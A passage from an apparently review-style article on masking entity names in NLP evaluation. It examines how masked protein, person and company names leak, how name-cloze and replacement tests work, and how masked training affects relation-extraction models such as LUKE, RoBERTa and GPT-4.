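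It can be hard to tell whether a leak mattered. When the name KRAS was hidden, one of Claude's explanations used only the supplied figures. But in another table in the same paper, Claude mentions a "codon-12 hotspot" and mutations in the "GTPase domain", even though the name was hidden there too. Both are textbook facts about KRAS, and neither is among the seven features that Cuccarese lists for each gene. The table may come from a run with other data, since it gives the mutation frequency as 38%. If it doesn't, Claude probably recognised the gene from a row of numbers.

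The most obvious way for a name to remain in a masked sentence is for the masking software to miss it. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, used a masking tool that finds about 91% of the entities it should. If it misses names independently, a sentence with five names has a 1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38% chance of keeping at least one.

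Protein datasets come with the names already annotated, which avoids most of this problem, but only for the proteins that the annotators marked. LLL's annotations seem to omit AsiA and sigma 70, so the masked copies of that sentence presumably still contain both names. Other researchers deliberately leave in the names of proteins outside the pair being classified. In "PROTEIN1 stimulates PROTEIN2 transcription and inhibits cotA transcription", the name cotA is a strong hint about PROTEIN1 to anyone who knows what regulates cotA.

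Ordinary words can identify a masked protein just as well. The sentence about KaiC that Erkan and colleagues used becomes "PROTEIN1 interacts rhythmically with PROTEIN2, PROTEIN, and PROTEIN". KaiC is part of the daily clock of certain bacteria, and few other proteins interact "rhythmically". In an example from Tikk and colleagues, the phrase "DNA binding protein" describes GerE. The phrase fits many proteins, but far fewer once the text also mentions *Bacillus subtilis* and spores.

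Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, show how such weak cues can identify people when combined. They gave AI agents anonymised records from the Netflix Prize, a well-known release of film ratings, along with public evidence to compare them with. In the setting with the least information, the agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. The figure doesn't carry over to GPT-4 reading masked protein sentences, because GPT-4 had no outside evidence to consult, but it is a reason to judge leftover clues together rather than separately.

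### Asking the model for the missing name

The simplest test of whether a model can identify a masked name is to ask for it. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) did this with novels in *Speak, Memory*, calling the task a name cloze. They took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each of 571 works of fiction, each passage containing one character's name and no other names. They masked the name, told the model that it had seen the passage in training, and required a guess. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got every answer wrong. Always answering "Mary" was right 0.6% of the time.

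GPT-4 recovered 98% of the names from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% from the first Harry Potter book, but about 2% from novels by Black authors and from English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. Recovery was higher for books with more copies online. Among books published before 1928, the correlation between recovery and the number of Google results was 0.74.

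That study used a GPT-4 from the same year as the one tested on the protein sentences. Many abstracts are free online, and LLL, IEPA and HPRD50 had been public for years, so GPT-4 could have restored some protein names from memorised sentences. However, an ordinary abstract is probably closer to an obscure novel than to *Alice* in how well GPT-4 memorised it.

A model that rarely recovers masked names may still recognise the passages they came from. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated passages from 20 English novels into six languages in which they could find no published translation. GPT-4o restored the masked name in only 6% of these passages, but it identified the book and its author 69% of the time when the name was left in. Masking names reduced this kind of recognition only modestly. A model might likewise remember what a paper found about two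 proteins without being able to fill in PROTEIN1.

Correct guesses are ambiguous too. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) tested the name cloze on about 100 scientific preprints from 2020, which the six models had probably trained on, and about 100 that appeared after the models' training data ended. Correct guesses separated the two groups about as well as chance, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.5. The stronger models also tended to do better on papers they couldn't have seen, which suggests that they were working the names out from context.

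This makes the name cloze a poor detector of memorised text, but it matters less for masking, because a model that infers that PROTEIN1 is GerE can recall facts about GerE just as well as one that has memorised the sentence.

The most thorough recent check comes from finance. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) masked company news and asked models to pick the right company from four in the same sector and size group. They chose wrong options with similar amounts of news coverage, so that always picking the company most often in the news would score 28% instead of 36%.

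The commercial models picked the right company 62% to 74% of the time. If a model recognises a share r of the companies and guesses the rest at the baseline rate b, its accuracy is a = r + (1 − r)b, so

r = (a − b) / (1 − b).

With b = 0.28, this gives between 47% and 64% of companies recognised. Dehkordi and colleagues conclude that "masking hides names, not companies".

A model can recognise a company without remembering how its shares later performed. Restoring the real names didn't improve the forecasts of the model that was best at recognising companies, and an open model that scored only 32% on the recognition test showed the same pattern in its forecasts. But masking doesn't always prevent recall. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models still reproduced economic and financial figures from before their training cut-off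 despite masking.

Masking can be hard to undo. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which tests trading agents on stock-market data, replaced stocks and dates with codes and reshuffled the codes between episodes. Ten attempts to undo the masking recovered the stock and date together at most 1.5% of the time, though the rate for the stock alone may be higher. By contrast, *CAME* (2026), a system for forecasting company revenue, replaced only the company's name in its prompts to GPT-4.1 mini. The paper warns that the exact dates, currency and size of revenue may still identify the company.

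Rehana and colleagues don't report a name-recovery check, though one would be easy to add. They could show GPT-4 each masked sentence and ask it to name both proteins, counting synonyms such as ERK2 and MAPK1 as the same answer. The baseline would have to account for guessing, because IEPA's annotation draws on only 16 names, and a model that always guessed the most common ones might appear to recognise many sentences.

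The masked score could then be reported separately for sentences where GPT-4 recovered both names and sentences where it didn't. If it recovered both names for 10% of the pairs, recalling facts through those names could account for at most 10 percentage points of its accuracy. A higher score on the recovered sentences would suggest recall but not prove it, because famous proteins may also appear in sentences that state the relation more plainly. Testing a model that recovers few names from the same sentences would help to separate the two explanations.

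### Names that overlap, repeat or share a label

Some protein names overlap in the text, so a placeholder can't replace one without altering the other. For example, the string "Arp2/3" contains the names of two proteins, Arp2 and Arp3. Both names use the same letters "Arp", and the "2/" splits Arp3's name into two pieces.

Tikk and colleagues dealt with this by treating any token that overlaps a protein name as part of the name. When both members of a candidate pair fell in one token, they gave it the special label "_ENT_1_AND_2_", so "The Arp2/3 complex" becomes "The _ENT_1_AND_2_ complex". The label appears only when two names are fused, and writers often fuse names because the proteins work together. If most such pairs in a dataset interact, masking creates a new shortcut, because a classifier can learn to predict an interaction whenever the label appears.

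The same rule can delete evidence. In INRAE's example "comK-independent mechanism of hag transcription", the word "independent" determines the relation between the two genes. If the software treats "comK-independent" as one token, the masked phrase becomes "PROTEIN1 mechanism of PROTEIN2 transcription", which suggests the opposite. A model that then predicted a relation would be wrong because of the masking, even though it had read the masked text correctly.

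Repeated names cause a different problem because many schemes label each mention separately. If a sentence names GerE twice, one mention may become PROTEIN1 and the other PROTEIN, so a clause about the second mention seems to describe a protein outside the candidate pair. When all the proteins outside the pair are labelled PROTEIN, they also look like the same protein. Placeholders also remove similarities between names, such as the shared "cot" in cotA and cotD, which suggests that the two are parallel items in a list and not interaction partners. Cuccarese similarly advises against masking names that carry functional meaning, such as drug names ending in "-mab", which marks a monoclonal antibody.

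Deußer and colleagues measured how much the choice of label matters. They gave GPT-4o mini the reasoning problems in the MuSR benchmark, whose texts average about nine different entities and 67 entity mentions each.

| What replaced a name such as "London" | Score on MuSR |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original text) | 73% |
| A distinct label for each entity, such as LOC-1 | 70% |
| A category shared by similar entities, such as CITY | 58% |
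| The same mark for every entity, such as REDACTED | 52% |

All three kinds of label remove the name, so losing access to memorised facts about London, for example, can't easily explain the 18-point gap between the best and the worst. More likely, the model lost track of which entity was which, though Deußer and colleagues add that answers with shared labels were also harder to score because the software couldn't translate them back into names. A researcher who had tried only the last method might have attributed its 21-point fall to the model's reliance on memorised knowledge.

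Rehana and colleagues use distinct labels for the candidate pair and one shared label for all other names. This probably does little harm in a sentence with three proteins, but it could matter more in sentences with many names.

### A reading test with the names removed

In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) tested on a large scale the idea that hiding names forces a model to read. They built about a million questions from stories on the websites of CNN and the *Daily Mail*, which both put bullet-point summaries beside their articles. For each question, they removed one entity from a bullet point, and the model had to find it in the article.

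*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* replaced entity names with markers such as ent212 to stop models from answering questions without reading the article. For example, a model trained on *Daily Mail* stories could complete the headline "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X" from memory. Software grouped all mentions of each entity under one marker and reshuffled the numbers every time a model saw a story, so that no model could learn whom a marker stood for. PROTEIN1 needs no reshuffling because it already stands for a different protein in each sentence. The paper claims that performance on the masked text "truly measures reading comprehension capability". Its best networks scored 63.8% on CNN and 69.0% on the *Daily Mail*, compared with 33.2% and 25.5% for always choosing the entity mentioned most often in the article.

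Their own examples show both of masking's weaknesses. One story repeats jokes about how tough ent164 is, such as that he "counted to infinity. twice". Anyone who knows the jokes will recognise Chuck Norris. This did little harm in 2015, because the networks were trained on the news stories themselves and had no broad pretraining that could have taught them about Chuck Norris. GPT-4 could probably identify him from the jokes.

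In other examples, masking removed information that a reader needs. In one story, the software gave "Kate Middleton" and "the Duchess of Cambridge" separate markers, although they are the same person, and the network was marked wrong for choosing the other marker. In another, a car bomb exploded "in X", and the network chose the province when the answer was the city. Without the names, nothing showed which kind of place the answer should be, and the researchers call the question unanswerable.

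A year later, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, asked what the test measured. A conventional classifier with eight kinds of hand-designed features scored 67.9% on CNN, higher than any of the 2015 networks. Its most useful feature was whether the words next to the gap in the question also appeared next to an entity in the article. Their neural network reached 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the *Daily Mail*. They also sorted 100 CNN questions by hand.

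| What the question required | Questions | Network's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the exact words around the gap | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue | 19 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing that would work, because the software had grouped mentions wrongly | 8 | 3 |
| More than a person could confidently manage | 17 | 1 |

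Hermann and colleagues believed that answering most questions required several sentences, but Chen and colleagues found only two questions that did. They concluded that the successful systems were doing something closer to single-sentence relation extraction than to understanding a whole story. Hiding the names kept models from using world knowledge, as intended, but a model could still do well by finding the one sentence that resembled the question.

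The last two rows bear more directly on comparisons between masked and unmasked scores. They cover the quarter of the questions that were faulty or too hard for a person, partly because of the masking. The network answered 69 of the 73 questions in the first three rows correctly, but only 74 overall. If a model scored 95% on the original stories and 74% on the masked ones, the 21-point gap would look like the contribution of world knowledge, but broken questions could account for most of it. Chen and colleagues didn't count how many of the 17 hardest questions would have become clear with the names restored, so the exact share is unknown.

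### When masked text is merely strange

Masked sentences are unusual text, and this alone can lower a model's score even when their meaning is clear. Chen and colleagues renumbered the markers so that the first entity in each story was always entity1, the second entity2, and so on. The names stayed just as hidden, but the network's score rose by 0.9 points on CNN and 0.6 on the *Daily Mail*. That network had been trained on hundreds of thousands of questions about masked stories. A prompted model such as GPT-4 has had no such training, so it may be more sensitive to the form of the label.

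Deußer and colleagues give examples of errors that masking can cause. One science question asks when a solar eclipse occurs, and the right answer is that the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun. Their software replaced the Earth and the Sun with numbered location placeholders, and the model chose a wrong answer because it could no longer identify which body was which, not because it lacked knowledge of eclipses. Another question asked which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science. With "Europe" masked, the model answered with a placeholder it had made up.

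When Deußer and colleagues hid the names in eleven benchmarks, the strongest of their five models, Qwen2.5-72B, lost the most, at 6.9 points on average. The weakest, Teuken-7B, lost 2.3. The researchers suggest that more capable models rely more on specific entities. That may be true, but Teuken scored about zero on two of the benchmarks with the names visible, so its average score had less room to fall.

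The largest drop was on RGB, a benchmark that tests how well models use retrieved documents, where GPT-4o mini fell from 80% to 32%. This drop is also the hardest to attribute to the loss of memorised knowledge, because the documents are meant to supply the facts and a model should need its memory less than on most other benchmarks. Each RGB text contains about 35 different entities, and a model has to connect the right ones across several passages after masking has made them nearly indistinguishable.

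Warning the model doesn't seem to help. Deußer and colleagues added a note to some prompts explaining that the text was anonymised and might lack context, and the scores barely changed. Rehana and colleagues also told GPT-4 about the placeholders, but given that result, the explanation may not have made the masked sentences as easy to read as the originals.

Varying the label would be a better safeguard. If GPT-4's score on LLL fell by 14 points with PROTEIN1 and PROTEIN2 but by only 5 with another neutral pair, at least 9 of the 14 points would come from the choice of labels rather than from the model's inability to recall memorised interactions. Rehana and colleagues used only one set of labels, so we can't tell from their results how much of the fall the labels caused.

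## Whether training on masked text makes models use context more

Researchers who mask names in training sentences hope the model will learn to rely more on the surrounding wording. Rehana and colleagues instead hid protein names from GPT-4 after OpenAI had trained it, so their scores could only show how well the model performed without the names.

Rehana and colleagues masked the names in the training sentences of their BERT models, but they didn't train a version with the names left in for comparison. Other researchers have made that comparison, but they usually test the masked model on masked sentences as well. The masked model may then have learned to use context more and still score lower, because the other model has the names available during the test.

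### Fine-tuning with placeholders

Mensah and colleagues compared masked and unmasked training on three datasets. Besides TACRED, they used REFinD, which covers relations in companies' financial filings, and BioRED, which covers genes, diseases and chemicals in biomedical abstracts. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large and LUKE-Large, which stores representations of common entities. They tested each model on the original sentences and on a harder version that replaced the names with others of the same type from Wikipedia, so that none of the test names appeared in the training data. The table gives the average F1 over three runs.

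| Model and input | TACRED, original | TACRED, replaced | REFinD, original | REFinD, replaced | BioRED, original | BioRED, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE, names | 71.1% | 63.8% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 56.9% | 51.8% |
| LUKE, masked | 63.6% | 61.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 40.2% |
| RoBERTa, names | 70.8% | 61.5% | 75.1% | 72.7% | 57.7% | 47.9% |
| RoBERTa, masked | 62.0% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 71.2% | 55.2% | 45.7% |

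On TACRED, masking lowered LUKE's score by 7.5 points with the original names but by only 2.1 with new ones. This fits the suspicion that names help partly because they recur in the training data. But the models trained on masked text never outscored those trained without masking, even on names that none of the models had been trained on. A related method, which replaces names with other names instead of placeholders, also scored below the unmodified models in all twelve comparisons.

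### The gap on BioRED

If the masked models were also tested on masked sentences, their scores on original and replaced names should be equal, because a person's original name and its replacement both become the same placeholder.

LUKE passes this check exactly on REFinD, and the TACRED scores are close. But on BioRED, masked LUKE fell by 13 points and masked RoBERTa by 9.5, while the standard deviations across runs were 0.6 to 1.9 points. Masked LUKE lost more from the replacement than LUKE with visible names, which lost 5.1 points. This makes no sense if the replacement changed only words hidden by the masking.

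Mensah and colleagues don't discuss the gap, but the study whose replacement procedure they followed, *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023), offers a partial answer. Its harder version of TACRED has 12,419 sentences instead of 15,509, because the researchers removed sentences with wrongly annotated entities, so the two test sets differ in more than names. Even so, none of the four masked models' scores changed by more than a point. RoBERTa with typed placeholders, for example, scored 60.9% on the original set and 61.3% on the harder one. Removing sentences could explain the small gaps on TACRED, but probably not a gap of 13 points.

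BioRED includes genes and diseases, but the 2023 procedure replaces only the names of people and organisations. Its list of new names contains 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations, with no separate category for genes or diseases. Mensah and colleagues don't explain how they found replacements of the right type for BioRED. If a replacement changed an entity's type label, the placeholder would have changed too. The masking may also have missed some mentions. An abstract may name the same gene five times, and if the software masked one mention but replaced all five, the masked model's input would have contained four new names.

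A reporting error is also possible. The appendix of the paper by Mensah and colleagues gives identical scores for original and replaced names on each relation in REFinD, although the overall scores differ. The abstract in the conference's record mentions only the general and financial datasets, so the BioRED results may be a late addition. Until someone explains the gap, the 40.2% shouldn't count as evidence about masked training. The smaller loss on original names, from 56.9% to 53.2%, doesn't depend on the replacement.

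The two studies also have different results on whether masking helps with new names. In the 2023 study, RoBERTa scored 49.3% on replaced names when the names were visible and 61.3% when placeholders hid them. Mensah and colleagues found 61.5% with visible names and 60.6% with placeholders. The masked scores are similar, so the studies differ mainly in how much new names lowered the unmasked model's score.

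The replacement procedure may explain this. It keeps replacing names in each sentence that the model still classifies correctly, up to 200 times, so it searches for names that cause errors. This search doesn't work on a masked model. The scores of unmasked models fell much less in the later study, which suggests that Mensah and colleagues used a milder version. The 12-point advantage therefore shows that masking protects a model from misleading names, but not that the masked model makes better use of context, since its own score hardly changed.

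### Losses from unfamiliar symbols

Some of the loss from masked training may have little to do with names. Zhou and Chen tested several input formats on the full TACRED test set and found that the effect of masking depended on the model.

| Input | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed placeholders, no names | 69.6% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Names marked with punctuation | 68.7% | 69.8% | 71.4% |
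| Names with typed markers | 71.5% | 72.9% | 71.0% |
| Names and types marked with punctuation | 70.9% | 72.7% | 74.6% |

In Zhou and Chen's experiments, replacing names enclosed in punctuation with typed placeholders raised BERT-Large's score by 0.8 points and lowered RoBERTa's by 10.5. Mensah and colleagues used the same punctuation for their unmasked models, and masking lowered their RoBERTa score by 8.8 points. Their result on TACRED seems to repeat Zhou and Chen's RoBERTa result, and it might have disappeared if they had used BERT.

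A likely reason is that RoBERTa handles new symbols poorly, which start with random values that the model has to adjust during fine-tuning. Zhou and Chen don't explain why BERT handles the same symbols so much better. LUKE is based on RoBERTa, so both models Mensah and colleagues tested may share the weakness.

BERT's small gain isn't clear evidence for masking either, because the placeholders included entity types and the names enclosed in punctuation didn't. When both inputs included types, BERT-Large scored 2.3 points higher with names than with placeholders.

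In Zhou and Chen's test on names absent from the training data, masking scored 0.6 to 9.5 points lower in all nine comparisons, which covered three models and three versions of TACRED. The scores combine two effects, so they can't rule out that the masked models learned to use context slightly better but lost more by lacking the information in the names.

### Weakening a name without deleting it

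Several methods try to keep a name's general meaning while making it harder for a model to rely on which entity it is. Mensah and colleagues proposed one that adds noise. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, before it processes the sentence. Their method leaves ordinary words alone but replaces the vector x of each piece of a name with

x′ = (1 − β)x + βz, where z = μ + σε.

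Here μ and σ are values that the model learns to calculate from x, and ε is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They set β to 0.5, so x′ is half the original vector and half the noisy version. Training then minimises

L = L_classification + α · KL(N(μ, σ) ‖ N(0, 1)).

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second measures how far the noisy version is from pure noise, which would contain no information about the name, and α balances the two. Because the second term penalises information about a name, the model should keep only what helps it choose the label. This method is called a variational information bottleneck. With β at 0.5 the bottleneck is leaky, since half of the original vector always gets through.

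The method it aimed to beat takes a causal view of names, treating the name as one influence on the label and the context as another. It finds entities whose vectors lie close to the original's and builds a convex hull around them, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the neighbours' vectors n₁ to nₖ:

c = w₁n₁ + … + wₖnₖ, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1.

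The method replaces the entity's own vector with the hull's centre. For GerE, the centre would ideally represent something like "a bacterial transcription factor" rather than GerE in particular.

| LUKE's input | TACRED, original | TACRED, replaced | REFinD, original | REFinD, replaced | BioRED, original | BioRED, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names kept | 71.1% | 63.8% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 56.9% | 51.8% |
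| Centre of similar names | 68.6% | 64.8% | 74.5% | 73.8% | 58.3% | 53.4% |
| Names with noise | 70.4% | 66.5% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 61.2% | 58.7% |

Both methods beat ordinary LUKE on replaced names in all three datasets, which masking never did. With added noise, LUKE's score on TACRED fell by 3.9 points when names were replaced, rather than 7.3, which suggests that it depended less on particular names.

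RoBERTa's results on BioRED don't fit this explanation. Noise raised its score by about 5 points on both original and replaced names, but the gap between the two scores grew slightly, from 9.8 to 10.5 points. The method seems to have improved the model without making it less dependent on names. Noise often helps models that are overfitting a small dataset, and that may explain the whole improvement.

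Mensah and colleagues also interpret the learned variance, σ², as a measure of whether the model relies on the name (low variance) or the context (high variance). But the method calculates σ from the name's vector before the main model has processed the sentence, so it can hardly measure how much the context contributed to a particular answer. The highest variances occur in relations such as the date of a company's founding, where one "entity" is a date, so the measure may mostly distinguish kinds of entity.

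Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, left training alone and corrected the finished model's answers. Their method, CoRE, runs the model on the full sentence, on the names with the context blanked out, and on an input with both removed. It then calculates

Y_final = Y_sentence − λ₁Y_names − λ₂Y_blank,

where each Y is the list of scores that the model gives to the possible labels. The second term removes what the model would have answered from the names alone. The third removes its general preference for some labels.

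The scores in this example are invented. A sentence mentions GerE and cotD without relating them, but the model scores "interacts" at 2.0 and "doesn't interact" at 1.5, so it wrongly predicts an interaction. From the names alone, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2. With λ₁ at 0.5 and λ₂ at 0, the correction subtracts half of each names-only score. This leaves 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1 for "interacts" and 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 for "doesn't interact", so the prediction changes to "doesn't interact".

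The researchers used validation data to choose both λ values from the range −2 to 2. A negative λ₁ would strengthen the names' influence, so the method can adapt to a dataset where names are useful. On TACRED, CoRE raised LUKE's F1 from 72.7% to 74.6%.

They also built a test that measures the use of context more directly than any overall score. It keeps only sentences that the model gets wrong from the names alone, so a model has to use the context to do well. The table gives F1 averaged over relations, so rare relations count as much as common ones.

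| Method | LUKE, TACRED | RoBERTa, TACRED | LUKE, Re-TACRED | RoBERTa, Re-TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 51.9% | 56.4% | 65.3% | 68.1% |
| Masking | 54.5% | 57.3% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| CoRE | 69.3% | 73.6% | 83.1% | 85.4% |

CoRE's large lead comes partly from the test's design, because the test selects sentences where the names-only answer is wrong and CoRE subtracts that answer. Masking has no such advantage, so its gains of 0.8 to 2.6 points look like modest evidence that masked training makes a model rely more on context.

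Even this evidence is doubtful, because the "masked" models may have seen the names. The 2022 study reports an F1 of 72.3% for masked LUKE on the full TACRED test set. The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, which has the same lead author, reports the same score for a version of "entity mask" that keeps both names and types. With the names removed and the types kept, LUKE scored 44.9%. The match could be a coincidence, but a 0.4-point loss from masking would be surprisingly small compared with the 7.5 points that Mensah and colleagues found.

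### Masking from the start of pretraining

Cohen and colleagues masked names in pretraining, and their results are the strongest evidence that masked training can change how a model uses text. The table compares their 1.7-billion-parameter models after training on 10 billion tokens. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and FEVER contains claims to check against evidence.

| Test | Trained on ordinary text | Trained on masked text |
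|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, question only | 24.7% | 1.1% |
| SQuAD, with the passage | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| FEVER, with the evidence | 84.1% | 93.9% |

These models were tested on masked text too, but Cohen and colleagues also gave a model trained on masked text the FEVER questions with the real names restored, a test that the relation extraction studies lack. Its score fell from 93.8% to 89.6%, which is still higher than any of their models trained on ordinary text (82.7% to 87.5%). The advantage therefore comes at least partly from how training changed the model, not only from hiding names in the test.

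It is less clear that the change is a shift from relying on memory to relying on context. In another experiment, the researchers varied how many of the recognised names they masked in pretraining. The scores are averages over several tests.

| Pretraining text | Questions with supporting text | Questions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.1% | 34.1% |
| Half of the names masked | 44.5% | 20.9% |
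| Three-quarters masked | 47.3% | 9.0% |
| All masked | 48.1% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary, then masked | 46.8% | 28.5% |

In the first four rows, reading improves as recall falls, which suggests that memorised facts had interfered with reading. But the model in the last row, which trained first on ordinary text and then on masked text, gained 3.7 of the 5 points available while keeping more than four-fifths of its recall. It recalled more than the half-masked model and still read better, so a model doesn't have to forget facts to read better. Cohen and colleagues don't report a model that received the same amount of extra ordinary text, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

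Masked pretraining also helped on questions with few names to mask. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score rose from 73.7% to 79.2%. Suppressing facts about named entities can't directly explain this gain. Perhaps a small model that uses less of its capacity to memorise names has more left for everything else. If so, the benefit might shrink in larger models.

Cohen and colleagues also tried shuffling, in which random names of the same type replaced the real ones. On questions with retrieved passages, shuffling raised the score by only 2.4 points, compared with 9.2 for placeholders. Models learn few true facts from shuffled text, so removing facts is probably not enough to explain the gain from placeholders. Placeholders may also help because they are consistent. Each has a number, and a name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model can follow PERSON184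 from one sentence to the next. If shuffling gave every mention a new name, the model could not have tracked entities this way.

### Why pretraining and fine-tuning give different results

Cohen and colleagues' models could learn what placeholders meant from billions of tokens. Mensah and colleagues introduced placeholders after RoBERTa had already learned to use names, and it had to learn the new symbols from a much smaller set of labelled sentences. Fine-tuning on so little text probably leaves most memorised facts in place and only teaches the model to classify sentences without names.

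Masking also harms performance less when the name is the answer than when it is a clue to the answer. To answer a question about who played a role in a film, a model can copy PERSON442 from the passage without knowing anything about the actor, and software then restores the actor's name. In relation extraction, the answer is a label such as "subsidiary" or "employee", and what a name means can help a model choose it.

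Cohen and colleagues' largest training run used 20 billion tokens, and they leave open whether the effect would hold in models trained on trillions. On SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests, their 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 65.8% when trained on masked text and 64.4% when trained on ordinary text. The original Llama, which Meta had trained on far more text, scored 68.5%.

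A more basic problem for protein interactions is that the software Cohen and colleagues used to find names recognises eleven kinds of entity, including people, organisations, products and works of art, but not genes or proteins. A sentence about GerE and cotD could have entered the pretraining text with both names unmasked. A biomedical version would need software that recognises proteins and their synonyms. Cohen and colleagues' method gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders. It would do the same to ERK2 and MAPK1, which are two names for one enzyme, so the model would learn about them as if they were different enzymes.

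## Whether masked scores predict performance on new names and new datasets

Most people who extract protein interactions want them from unannotated papers. A masked score comes from an annotated dataset, so its practical value depends on how well it predicts performance on other material. That material can be new in four ways.

| What is new | Example | What a masked score shows |
|---|---|---|
| The names, in familiar sentences | A recently discovered protein takes GerE's place | Almost exactly how a masked model will do, because its input stays the same |
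| The sentences, about known names | Another paper on GerE and cotD | How well the model handles new wording, if the test sentences really are new |
| The dataset and its annotation rules | A model trained on LLL receives sentences from IEPA | Very little |
| The relation | A model trained on one chemical modification of proteins has to find another | Nothing, unless the masking also hides the words for the relation |

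### New names in familiar sentences

Name replacement, the closest alternative to masking as a test, swaps the names for other real ones. The text still looks ordinary, so unfamiliar symbols can't explain a lower score, but the new names have associations of their own.

TACRED suits this test because its names recur often. Wang and colleagues (2023) counted only 420 different subjects in TACRED's 15,509 test sentences, and one of them, ShopperTrak, is the subject of 270. When they replaced the names of people and organisations with others of the same type, F1 fell from 72.7% to 45.0% for LUKE and from 74.6% to 49.3% for RoBERTa with Zhou and Chen's typed markers.

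Some errors occurred even though the sentence stated the relation explicitly. One sentence describes Assaf Ramon as the son of the astronaut Ilan Ramon, and LUKE correctly labelled them as parent and child. When their names were replaced with Aaron Morgan and Ángel Guillermo Heredia Hernández, LUKE predicted no relation, though the sentence still contained the words "the son of". It may have been relying on the shared surname.

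The study's repeated search for damaging names explains part of these drops. Suppose a model classifies a sentence correctly with 99% of all possible names. If the test tries up to 200 random names, the chance that the model is right every time is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%, so the test would record an error for 87% of such sentences. LUKE's 45.0% is therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate of how it would perform on a single unfamiliar name.

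With typed placeholders, LUKE scored about 45% on both the original and the altered sentences. A masked score therefore predicts very well how the same masked model will do on new names, but only because the placeholder is the same whichever name it covers. It can't predict how a model will do when the new names are visible. LUKE's masked score happens to match its worst-case score with visible names, while RoBERTa's masked score is 12 points higher than its worst-case score.

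### Replacements that change the type or the plausibility

In *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of name replacement on TACRED. They tested six models, one of them in two versions, on 6,277 sentences whose entities they could link to Wikidata, a public database of facts. The table gives the F1 scores when they replaced both names.

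| Replacement | Example | Average | LUKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Same role | Michelangelo painted the Scream | 48.1% | 64.9% |
| Same type | Barack Obama painted the Balloon Girl | 39.2% | 57.3% |
| Different type | Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall | 16.0% | 31.7% |
| Masking | A mask symbol in place of each name | 14.5% | 27.7% |

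The researchers also replaced only the subject or only the object, bringing the total to 12 altered test sets. Across all 12, average F1 fell from 68.0% to 35.0%, a relative fall of 48.5%, but that average combines tests of very different things.

A same-role replacement comes from another sentence with the same relation. The altered sentence is false but plausible, and a model may still guess the right label from the new name. A same-type replacement comes from a sentence with a different relation, so the new name may lead the model to a wrong label, and the claim is often absurd. A different-type replacement uses a name of another entity type, such as an aerospace company in place of a painter. This can change the right label. For example, replacing Italy with a city in "He lives in Italy" changes the relation from country of residence to city of residence. Nolano and colleagues found that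 this happened in only 1% to 7% of the altered sentences for the relations most at risk.

The same-role and same-type results are therefore the most informative about ordinary new names. LUKE lost 7 points with same-role names and 15 with same-type names. The smaller loss is close to the 7.3 points Mensah and colleagues found with their replacements, and far below the 28 points in the study that searched for damaging names. These comparisons are approximate, because the original scores seem to come from the full test set.

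Nolano and colleagues take the low average scores on masked text as proof that models rely on names. Those averages include two versions of one model that scored almost zero whenever a name was masked. One version allows only relations that fit the entities' types, and masked entities had no type. Without this model, scores average 31% across the three masked test sets and 28% when entities are replaced with ones of a different type, so masking is no longer the most damaging change.

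They also conclude that the models make little use of entity types, since at most about half of the predictions on sentences with replaced names fitted the new types. This conflicts with Peng and colleagues' finding that types carry most of the useful information in a name. However, the check seems to count "no relation" as a misfit, although entities of any two types can be unrelated. The models often chose that label when the names were unexpected, so the result may reflect this tendency more than a failure to use types.

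Masked scores can be misleading predictors of how a model trained on visible names will perform on new ones. LUKE scored 57% to 65% with new names of a suitable type but only 28% with masks. GPT-4 also learned from unmasked text, although Rehana and colleagues' prompt explained the placeholders. To estimate how GPT-4 would do on unfamiliar proteins, researchers could replace GerE and cotD with other proteins from *Bacillus subtilis*. Using a human protein such as p53 would introduce a new problem by making the sentence biologically odd.

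### New sentences about known names

Masked scores can also be too high, because a model can memorise the rest of a sentence even when the names are masked. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, measured how similar the test examples are to the training examples in AIMed, a collection of abstracts with annotated protein interactions. They masked every protein name in both sets, matched each test example to the most similar training example, and averaged the cosine similarities of their word counts.

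| | Random split | Split by document |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, single words | 97.0% | 67.1% |
| Similarity, three-word sequences | 73.2% | 20.8% |
| F1, BioBERT | 77.9% | 64.4% |
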